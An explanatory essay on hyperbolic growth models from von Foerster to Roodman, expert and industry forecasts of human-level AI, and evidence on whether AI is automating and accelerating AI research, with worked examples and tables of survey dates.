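Growth slowed because people had fewer children. The mathematician Hart (2026), in *News just in*, notes that births worldwide fell from 32 a year per thousand people in 1960 to 16 now, and the average number of children per woman fell from five to 2.2. Two-thirds of people now live in countries where women have fewer than the 2.1 children needed to keep the population steady, according to Nater (2026), in *Experts*. More people still produced more technology, and food production more than kept up with population. But as countries became richer and healthier, and contraception became easier to get, people chose to have smaller families. The feedback stopped because extra wealth no longer led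 to faster population growth.

Cohen told Newsweek that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the equation but unfair to the paper, which ends by recommending smaller families. Von Foerster and his students wanted a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold population steady as a thermostat holds temperature. They calculated that this meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family, which is close to what has happened. They mentioned legislation and heavy taxes on larger families as possible methods. Some governments did use coercion, most notably China's, but in most countries the birth rate fell without it.

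Researchers still disagree about whether the forecast was meant seriously. In 2026, as the predicted date approached, *Science* published a reassessment by Javier Birchenall, *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, the complex-systems researcher Rocha (2026) credits Birchenall with recovering the original paper's innovation in modelling, early successes and final failure, but thinks he missed the joke. When they discussed the paper, von Foerster told Rocha that he wanted to show how hopeless it is to assume that a system will go on behaving as it has, and to persuade people to limit population growth before the planet did it for them.

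The archives partly support Rocha. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, found that von Foerster, who had trained as a magician, planned to have humanity "choke" to death but changed it to the funnier "squeezed". But he also defended the work fiercely. When *Science* sent him a letter that he took for criticism, he wrote a withering reply, then had to revise it hurriedly when he learned that the letter was a joke too.

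The forecast was also conditional. The paper's subtitle includes the words "if it grows as it has grown", and population did not keep growing that way. So von Foerster probably wasn't wrong about what would happen in 2026, but it was a mistake to treat his equation as a law of population growth.

### From population to technology and output

Von Foerster and his students offered only a loose explanation of why a larger population should grow faster. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, the economist Kremer (1993) gave a more exact one based on two assumptions. The first is that more people have more ideas, which everyone can then use, so technology improves at a rate proportional to population. The second, from Thomas Malthus, is that population grows until there is only just enough food, so it rises in step with technology. Together, these assumptions make the growth rate of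 population proportional to population, which is the hyperbolic equation again.

Kremer's population estimates go back to one million BC. DeLong (1998) gives some of them: 170 million people in the year 1, 265 million in 1000, 1.8 billion in 1900 and 2.5 billion in 1950. Between 1900 and 1950 the population was about ten times as large as in the first thousand years, and its annual percentage growth rate was about fifteen times as high. Given that the ancient figures are largely guesswork, the growth rate was roughly proportional to population. DeLong says this relationship held until about 1950.

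Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the much more populous lands of Europe, Asia and Africa. As the theory predicts, the places that began with more people later had more advanced technology and denser populations. This comparison is better evidence than a fitted curve because it tests the cause directly. But there were only a few such places, and they also differed in climate and in which plants and animals people could domesticate.

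In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, applied similar mathematics to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. This measure can keep accelerating after population growth slows if each person produces more. In Roodman's model, the growth rate depends on the size of the economy but also varies by chance, so the model produces a range of possible futures instead of a single curve. He fitted it to estimates that begin in 10,000 BC or earlier, and most of the historical figures fell near the middle of the range it would have predicted.

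When Roodman's model starts from the world economy of 2019, nearly all of its simulated futures reach infinite output, half of them by 2047. The median date is close to Kurzweil's 2045, though Roodman used no data about computers.

A version without chance shows where such a date comes from. If Y is world output, suppose its growth rate is

g = sYᴮ,

where s is a constant and B measures how strongly size affects growth. The time left before infinity is then 1/(B × g). For illustration, take B = 0.55, so that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%. Roodman's model put growth in 2020 at about 7%, in the middle of its range. At that rate, the time left is 1/(0.55 × 0.07), or 26 years, which gives 2046.

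But the world economy was growing at only about 3% a year before the pandemic. Using that rate leaves 61 years and moves the date to 2081. The model predicted 7% because it gave much more weight to thousands of years of acceleration than to the last few decades, when growth had been fairly steady. Its early date therefore depends on the economy returning to the old trend.

Roodman did not believe in infinite output either. When he added natural resources to the model, the infinities disappeared, and explosive growth could turn into collapse as the economy used up what it depended on. In a companion essay, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), he wrote that the failure of the 1960 forecast should humble anyone who predicts humanity's path. He concluded that the world economy tends towards instability and has a wide range of possible futures. That claim is more modest than a singularity in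 2047, and the evidence supports it better.

### How AI could restart the feedback

For most of history, extra output fed more people, some of whom had new ideas, which raised output again. Extra output no longer leads to more people. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) uses this change to explain why growth in output per person has been steady in the richest countries for about 150 years, after speeding up over the previous 10,000.

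AI might replace the broken link. If a computer program can do a researcher's work, a company can spend its profits on chips and electricity to run more copies of it. In *1960* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander described this as turning money into researchers. This feedback could also be much faster than the original, since raising and educating a human researcher takes 25 years or more. Davidson considers whether AI could cause "explosive growth", which he defines as world output growing by more than 30% a year. At that rate the economy would double in under three years.

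Whether this produces a hyperbola depends on how much harder each new discovery is than the last. Suppose a population of AI researchers takes four years to double in size, through better designs and the money those designs earn. If discoveries stay equally hard, twice as many researchers might achieve the next doubling in two years. If discoveries get harder just fast enough to cancel the extra effort, every doubling takes four years. If they get harder faster than that, each doubling takes longer than the last.

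| How hard discoveries become | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| No harder | Takes half as long | 8 years |
| Harder, cancelling the extra effort | Takes equally long | 40 years |
| Harder still | Takes 41% longer | About 300 years |

Only the curve in the first row reaches infinity at a finite date. The second row is ordinary exponential growth, and in the third the growth rate keeps falling. Vinge's half-joking law that software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware belongs to the third row.

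Physical limits could also stop the feedback. Each copy of a program needs chips and electricity, and somebody has to build the factories and power stations that supply them. Even if AI did all the thinking, a drug trial or a new mine would still take time, and such steps would set the pace once everything else was fast.

Population growth stopped accelerating while there was still enough food, because people wanted different things once they were better off. AI growth could stop accelerating for a similar reason. Voters might decide that machines were changing their lives too quickly, or investors might find that more AI researchers no longer earned enough to pay for the chips. A curve fitted to earlier growth would not predict either change.

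### Kurzweil's milestones and Kevin Kelly's objection

Kurzweil drew a different kind of curve in a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". Each point is a milestone in evolution or human history, such as the origin of life or the invention of writing. The horizontal axis shows how long ago it happened, and the vertical axis shows how long the next milestone took to arrive. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step is a tenfold change in the number of years. The points lie close to a straight line that falls towards the present, which means the gaps between milestones get shorter.

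The writer Kevin Kelly objected in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a Technium essay first published about twenty years ago, that such a chart always puts the singularity near the present. Kurzweil had stopped his line about thirty years before the essay appeared. When the journalist Kevin Drum extended the line to his own day, the singularity seemed to be happening already. Kelly added that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the same graph in 1800, it would have put the singularity in 1800.

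If a historian picks one event from a million years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, one from 10,000 and so on down to ten, the gaps between them are 900,000 years, 90,000, 9,000, 900 and 90. On Kurzweil's axes these gaps form a straight line, whatever the events were. People remember recent history in more detail, so a list of "major" events will tend to look like this even if the pace of change never varied. The older milestones are also useless for choosing a date, because for an event a million years ago it makes no visible difference whether the gaps are shrinking towards 2000 or 2045.

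Kelly applied the same objection to exponential growth in general, and there he was right for a different reason. An exponential curve has the same growth rate everywhere, so no point on it is special. On an ordinary graph, something that doubles every two years looks steepest at the right-hand edge. When the graph is extended by ten years, the quantity is 32 times as large, the part that used to look steep looks almost flat, and the steepest part is at the new edge.

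The growth rate of a true hyperbola, by contrast, changes in a way that points to one particular date. Von Foerster's graph also had logarithmic axes, but his points would have bent away from a straight line if he had measured the time left to the wrong date. Von Foerster and his co-authors claimed that someone using their equation and the population evidence of the day could have predicted the date to within 300 years under Charlemagne, 110 under Elizabeth I and 30 under Napoleon. They did not show these calculations, but Hart's doubling times allow a simple check. On a hyperbola each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so all the remaining doublings together take as long as the most recent one did.

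| World population doubled to | Year | Time the doubling took | Date of infinity it implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1805 | More than 300 years | After 2105 |
| 2 billion | 1926 | 121 years | 2047 |
| 4 billion | 1974 | 48 years | 2022 |
| 8 billion | 2022 | 48 years | 2070 |

Kelly's objection, which implies that the time left stays the same, did not apply to population before 1974. The time left until the projected date of infinite population fell from more than 300 years to 121 and then to 48, as it should when a real date is approaching. Since 1974 his objection has applied perfectly. The population's next doubling took as long as the previous one, and when it ended the projected date was still 48 years away.

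Roodman's date can also slip. If the world economy keeps growing at 3% a year, the simple formula above will always put infinity 61 years ahead. In 1990 it would have given 2051, and in 2020 it gave 2081. Roodman's full model avoids this by using all of economic history, but its date will still have to move later if growth stays steady for long enough.

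## How expert forecasts of human-level AI have moved

Most predicted dates for human-level AI come from judgement rather than fitted curves. One person's guess is weak evidence, so researchers have collected old forecasts and surveyed large groups of specialists to see how expectations change.

### A collection of old forecasts

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 included a date for human-level machines. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the middle of the range if the forecaster gave one, or the year with a 50% chance if the forecaster gave odds. The resulting dates often differed by fifty years.

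Armstrong and Sotala used these dates to test two popular ideas about AI forecasters. The first is that they expect AI to arrive just before they would die, in time to save them. Of the 55 forecasters whose life expectancy could be estimated, only 12 gave a date within five years of their expected death. The second is that forecasters always predict AI in 15 to 25 years, soon enough to make their work seem important but too late for them to be proved wrong in mid-career. This idea had some support, since 34 of the 95 dates (36%) were 16 to 25 years ahead.

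They also concluded that experts' forecasts looked just like everyone else's. This well-known claim came from a misread spreadsheet, as AI Impacts explained in *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* The column they had taken to mean "expert" recorded how each forecaster had reached a date. It marked 62 forecasts as relying on an expert's unexplained opinion, including one by the journalist Brad Darrach. The 33 forecasts they had counted as non-expert included some by AI researchers who had given reasons. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec appeared in both groups.

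Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong recounted the forecasts by profession. Among researchers who aimed at general intelligence, 54% of predicted dates were 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers and 47% among futurists. The groups were small, but they seem to differ. The difference doesn't show which group is right, since nearly all the forecasts that had come due by 2012 had failed.

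### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked 170 people when machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2040, according to *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2014). The mean was later, at 2081, because respondents could choose years as late as 5000 but could not choose years that had already passed.

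The computer scientist Toby Walsh objected to the sample in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) because 72 of the 170 respondents had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, a field likely to attract people who think such intelligence is near. Their median forecast was 2040, compared with 2048 among those at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI and 2050 among members of a Greek AI association.

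Later surveys went to researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey that 352 researchers answered, 21% of those contacted. They forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This standard is much harder to meet than Müller and Bostrom's because it covers every task and includes cost. The combined forecast was an even chance by 2061.

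AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with almost identical questions and received 738 replies (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). The date had moved by one year, to 2060. The next survey, in October 2023, had 2,778 participants, and the date moved to 2047 (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). OpenAI had released ChatGPT between these two surveys. AI Impacts also invited authors from six conferences and journals in 2023, instead of two, so some of the change may come from asking different people.

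Only one of these studies followed the same people over time. For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang and colleagues (2022) surveyed some of the 2016 respondents again in 2019 and found that their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was small enough that this change could be due to chance.

| Survey | What the machines must do | Even chance by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Match an adult human | About 2022 | 50 |
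| 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 | About 27 |
| 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 | Every or almost every task that people can do | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 | 24 |

The joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away fits enthusiasts who publish their forecasts better than it fits the field as a whole. The figure in the last column never falls as low as 20, and it dropped by 21 years in the seven years between 2016 and 2023. The 1972 survey's median date of 2022 was too early, but it was far closer than Simon's deadline of 1980 or 1985.

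### Tasks and occupations

Respondents to the same surveys gave much later dates when asked about occupations instead of tasks. A randomly chosen group was asked when machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The forecast was 2138 in the 2016 survey (122 years away), 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. The 2023 date was 48 years earlier than the previous year's, but still 69 years later than the date for tasks.

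This gap makes little sense, because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply can do every job. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, explain the gap by saying that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines. But both questions told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). A more likely reason is that "every task" is abstract, while "occupation" makes people think of a surgeon or a teacher. The occupations question also followed questions about particular jobs, including one that the respondent expected to be among the last to be automated.

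Smaller changes in wording matter too. Some respondents named the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Others gave the chance at fixed times, such as 10 or 20 years ahead, and tended to be more cautious. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such differences move forecasts by ten to fifteen years, about as much as the shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That shift is still meaningful because AI Impacts used the same mixture of wordings both times, but the 2047 estimate is much less precise than it looks.

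The researchers also have to turn thousands of answers into one date. As Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, they fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and both steps require judgement. Suppose three respondents put the chance of human-level AI by 2047 at 80%, 50% and 20%. The average is 50%, so the group's date is 2047. If the most doubtful respondent decides that it will never happen, the average falls to 43% and the group's date moves later, although the middle respondent's date is still 2047.

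### Dates given in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters every month. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and most qualified by finishing in the top 2% of a tournament run by an American intelligence agency.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when a commercially available AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do. The AI had to cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour. Experts gave a median date of 2050 and superforecasters 2047 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

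Those dates assume that the milestone comes before 2100, to which both groups gave an 80% chance. The experts' overall forecast for 2050 is therefore a chance of about 40% (0.8 × 0.5). For the overall chance to be 50%, the chance under the institute's assumption has to be 62.5%. The experts put that chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so it would reach 62.5% in roughly 2057 or 2058. The question was also about when most of the panel would agree that such an AI exists, which could be some time after it does.

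Leaders of AI companies give much earlier dates. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in two to three years, around 2028 or 2029. Earlier in the year he had said three to five years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, he suggests training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

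In November 2026, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, the news site Digg reported. Minimal AGI is his term for an AI that can do the mental tasks people can typically do. Unlike most forecasters, he has hardly changed his date: in a 2011 blog post, he gave 2028 as his average estimate.

| Forecaster | What must exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | An AI that can do typical people's mental tasks | 65% chance before 2028 |
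| Hassabis | An AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Superforecasters | An AI better than top professionals in all non-physical occupations, at limited cost | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI experts on the same panel | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

Different definitions explain part of the twenty-year gap. Legg's standard is the easiest to meet, and a single occupation that is hard to automate could delay the panel's date for years. But Hassabis's test is in one respect harder than the panel's, because hardly any physicist could have done what Einstein did, and he still expects an AI to pass it much sooner. So the two sides also disagree about how fast AI will improve.

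Anthropic found a similar gap when it put the same questions to its own staff and the public. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of staff and 39% of American adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff think that by then AI could handle four-fifths or more of the work they do now, compared with 5% of American workers. The question about one's own work is a poor test of optimism, because many Anthropic employees write software, which AI does well, while many other people drive, cook or nurse. The question about discoveries is the same for everyone, and the gap there is still 52 percentage points.

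The public has sometimes expected human-level AI sooner than experts have. In Walsh's 2017 survey, the non-experts' median forecast was 2039, about two decades earlier than the experts', according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). The non-experts were readers of an online article about a program that had beaten professional poker players, so they were probably more impressed by AI than most people.

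### Forecasts that AI has overtaken

Nearly all the forecast dates for human-level AI are still in the future, but some of the same groups also forecast smaller steps that have now happened. The clearest case is in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers. Their median forecast was about 2054 for AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a $1 million prize for each (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, came in November 2026, about 28 years earlier than that forecast.

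The Forecasting Research Institute's panel did only a little better. In 2025 its experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving one of these problems, or helping substantially, by 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040. One surprise at those odds would be weak evidence against the panel, but it also underestimated the pace of progress elsewhere. In spring 2026 its experts predicted the longest software tasks AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. Their median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, a new Anthropic model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

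Todd, who writes about AI and argued in 2025 that human-level AI might come by 2030, compared many such forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that he had underestimated it too. Most of his examples are test scores and company revenues. The cautious forecasters were right about the wider economy, as Todd acknowledges, because AI has not yet had large effects on growth or employment.

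Forecasts have therefore erred in both directions. Good and Simon expected human-level or better machines decades too early. Researchers in the 2010s mostly expected them after 2040, and surveys since then have brought the date forward. The newer surveys do not prove that 2061 was wrong, because they are also forecasts. But AI can be called late only by the standards of the 1960s enthusiasts, since it is on time or early by those of the 2016 survey.

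Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, moved their forecasts for AGI later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026).

### Company leaders and outside panels

People who run AI companies need to attract investors and staff, and predicting human-level AI within three years helps them do both. Their bolder public forecasts have often failed. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), on the website AI Forecast Ledger, listed five predictions as settled by September 2026, only one of them correct. That one was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures included Elon Musk's forecast of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The sample is tiny and was chosen because the predictions were prominent, and the site counts a forecast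 that came true a few months late as a miss.

Todd judges the company leaders less harshly. He thinks readers would have done well to expect their six-month predictions to take six to 18 months. If the same ratio held for longer forecasts, Hassabis's two to three years would become two to nine, or roughly 2028 to 2035. Nobody has shown that it does, but even 2035 is well before 2050.

Company leaders also see models that the public cannot use. Outside panels mostly judge from released products, and their answers can be out of date by the time an institute publishes them. The spring 2026 panel, for example, answered before that autumn's results in mathematics. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on political questions that resolved soon enough for them to learn from their mistakes. Armstrong and Sotala argued that experts become reliable when they get that kind of feedback, and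 nobody has had any on forecasts of human-level AI.

The panel's answers can also be misread. The institute had to revise its first report, *Introducing LEAP*, after critics found that it had treated some answers as the probabilities of slow, moderate or rapid AI progress. The institute had asked people to predict what share of the panel would later describe progress in 2030 in each of those ways. The two can differ, because someone certain that progress will be moderate may still expect 30% of the panel to call it slow.

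Sarma and colleagues are reassured that surveys, prediction markets and calculations based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the people behind all three read one another's work and reacted to the same new models. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala identified a deeper difficulty, which is that people can predict steady work fairly well but can't predict when someone will have a necessary new idea. They gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody could sensibly predict when it would be solved.

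## Forecasts that AI will automate AI research by 2028

Several recent forecasts estimate when AI systems will be able to do the work of AI researchers. Progress may then no longer have to wait for people to come up with new ideas, and the feedback loop that Good described could begin. A scenario called AI 2027 puts the automation of AI research in 2027, and OpenAI is aiming for March 2028.

### The AI 2027 scenario

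*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional company that uses each of its AI models to help build the next. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. The first big step in the story is a "superhuman coder", which co-author Eli Lifland described on the Lawfare podcast as a system that is as good as the best human programmer but much faster and cheaper.

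AI 2027 describes a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, has a superhuman AI coder by March 2027. The coder speeds up the company's research so much that by the end of the summer an AI is better than any human AI researcher. By the end of the year there is a superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses people at all intellectual work.

The title "AI 2027" suggests more certainty than the forecasters had. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* gives median dates of 2028, 2030 and 2033 for a superhuman coder, and two of the three forecasts allowed at least a 10% chance that it would come after 2050. When a critic complained about the title in *Comments on AI 2027*, a team member replied that 2027 was roughly the most likely single year.

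An event's most likely year can come before the year when its total probability passes 50%. Suppose a forecaster gives the superhuman coder a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 17% in 2027, 13% in 2028, 9% in 2029 and 7% in 2030, and spreads the other 49% over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the total does not pass 50% until 2030. If 2027 ends without a superhuman coder, the scenario will be late, but the forecasts behind it will not have failed.

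By the end of 2025, the team had moved its forecasts later. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reports that the team expected AI to write software on its own in the early 2030s and to reach superintelligence in 2034. Kokotajlo wrote that events seemed to be moving "somewhat slower" than the scenario. In 2026, after coding agents improved quickly, the team moved its forecasts earlier again. gentic.news' *AI-2027 Authors Accelerate AGI Timelines, Citing Rapid Progress in Agentic Coding* gives a median forecast of about mid-2028 for an "automated coder".

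| Forecast | Made in | What must exist | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, the story | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | March 2027 |
| AI 2027, the forecasters' medians | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028, 2030 and 2033 |
| OpenAI's target | October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| AI 2027 team, first revision | Late 2025 | AI that writes software on its own | Early 2030s |
| AI 2027 team, second revision | 2026 | Automated coder | About mid-2028 |

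Such large revisions in both directions suggest that the evidence only loosely constrains the dates. In a note added in December 2025, the forecasters said they relied heavily on intuitive judgement. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, published a simpler model in its *Notes* in February 2026. That model projects that AI will do 99% of AI research and development around 2032.

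### OpenAI's target

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had an internal goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though he admitted it might fail completely. An earlier goal was an automated "research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company met this goal, and defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

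The 2028 target is looser than it sounds. The automated researcher OpenAI describes would still work under human supervision, so the company could meet the target even if people chose every problem. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether it had succeeded.

### When a feedback loop speeds up

A simple model shows what automated research would have to achieve before progress ran away. Research needs people or AI systems to do the thinking, and computing power to run the experiments:

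R = Lᵃ × C¹⁻ᵃ,

where R is research output, L is labour, C is computing power, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much labour matters. If a is ½, doubling the labour alone multiplies output by √2, or 1.41, while doubling both labour and computing power doubles it.

Ideas also get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that the chip industry in 2014 needed 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep chips improving at the same pace. AI ability has no natural unit, so a doubling here can mean that the same chips do twice as much useful work. Let d be the amount of research needed for one doubling divided by the amount needed for the previous one, and let m be the factor by which each doubling multiplies the available research labour.

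With a fixed amount of computing power, each doubling then takes d ÷ mᵃ times as long as the last. Progress accelerates only if mᵃ is greater than d, meaning that each gain in ability raises research output by more than it raises the difficulty of the next gain.

The table gives two invented cases. In both, a is ½, d is 1.6 and the first doubling takes 12 months. The only difference is that doubling ability quadruples useful labour in one case and doubles it in the other.

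| Doubling of ability | Labour rises fourfold each time | Labour doubles each time |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9.6 months | 13.6 months |
| Third | 7.7 months | 15.4 months |
| Fourth | 6.1 months | 17.4 months |
| Fifth | 4.9 months | 19.7 months |
| All five | About 3.4 years | About 6.5 years |

In the first case, research output doubles each time while the difficulty rises by 60%, so each doubling takes 80% as long as the one before. The formula would fit all the later doublings, infinitely many of them, into another 20 months. That is impossible, so something outside the model would have to stop the acceleration. In the second case, output rises by only 41%, and the doublings slow down even though AI does more and more of the research. Automating research therefore does not guarantee an explosion.

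### Success rates at OpenAI

OpenAI measures how often its AI agents finish the jobs its researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the November 2026 figures. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human help an estimated 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

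On the longer tasks, the ratio of successes to failures rose 3.6-fold in seven months. If it kept rising at that pace until March 2028, agents would complete about 92% of these tasks. But the tasks take a day at most, while a research project can take months.

The rise may also have causes other than better agents. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. The success rate would rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers learned to hand over only the jobs that agents do well, but the figures would understate the improvement if researchers began delegating harder jobs. The figures also depend on an AI program's judgment of which tasks succeeded and on estimates of task length.

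The averages combine very different results for different kinds of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. A project that needed one job of each kind would succeed without human help about one time in five, if the results were independent. Code that works may still not be good enough to use. In another note, METR reports that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard programming test.

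Agents also do little of the work of deciding what to study. In August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, but only a tiny part of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. The ratio counts all hours of agent work, whether or not the work was useful.

Researchers surveyed for the same November report said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep their coding agents. If those two losses are equally harmful, the formula above gives a value of about 0.41 for a, and each loss cuts research output by about 19%. Losing the agents would then cut output by the same amount, so having them raises a team's output by roughly 23%. A gain of that size is useful but far from runaway progress, though the estimate is rough and rests on a hypothetical question.

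### The fall in pretraining loss

Besides the success rates of agents, researchers can track how fast the models themselves improve by measuring their loss. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, so a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

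In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the losses of the company's models on a sample of its own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, the probability typically given to the correct next piece of code rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the last model.

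*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to pretraining loss data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Automated AI research may not explain the recent drop in loss. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of stored-up human research at once. From GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the autumn of 2026, loss fell from 0.91 to about 0.76, or roughly 0.04 a year. If the recent drop was mostly catching up, that average is a fairer measure of progress than the recent rate, and it is only twice the old rate.

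Loss also fails to measure much of what makes a model useful. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for solving problems. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being nearly three years apart. GPT-5.2 was far more capable, so anyone tracking only loss would have thought that AI had stalled.

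Mowshowitz also raises problems with the measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into pieces, which can change the score, and the test sample was small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

### Whether AI is already speeding up research

METR tried to answer this more directly by examining Anthropic from the inside. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz puts this several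 months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but outsiders can't check much of the evidence behind them and have to rely largely on METR's judgement.

Another explanation, from the blogger nostalgebraist in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, is that Anthropic may have made the same change as OpenAI, but later. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. If AI agents had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the leading models would now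 be improving four times as fast as before 2024, and they are not.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports part of this explanation. Three of its four measures of AI ability began rising faster at about the time reasoning models arrived, when agents were still too weak to do much research. This suggests that a new training method can double the pace of progress by itself. That kind of jump may not happen again, while a feedback loop should produce more of them.

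A small experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gives better evidence of cause. It randomly assigned researchers one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes AI models. Researchers with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

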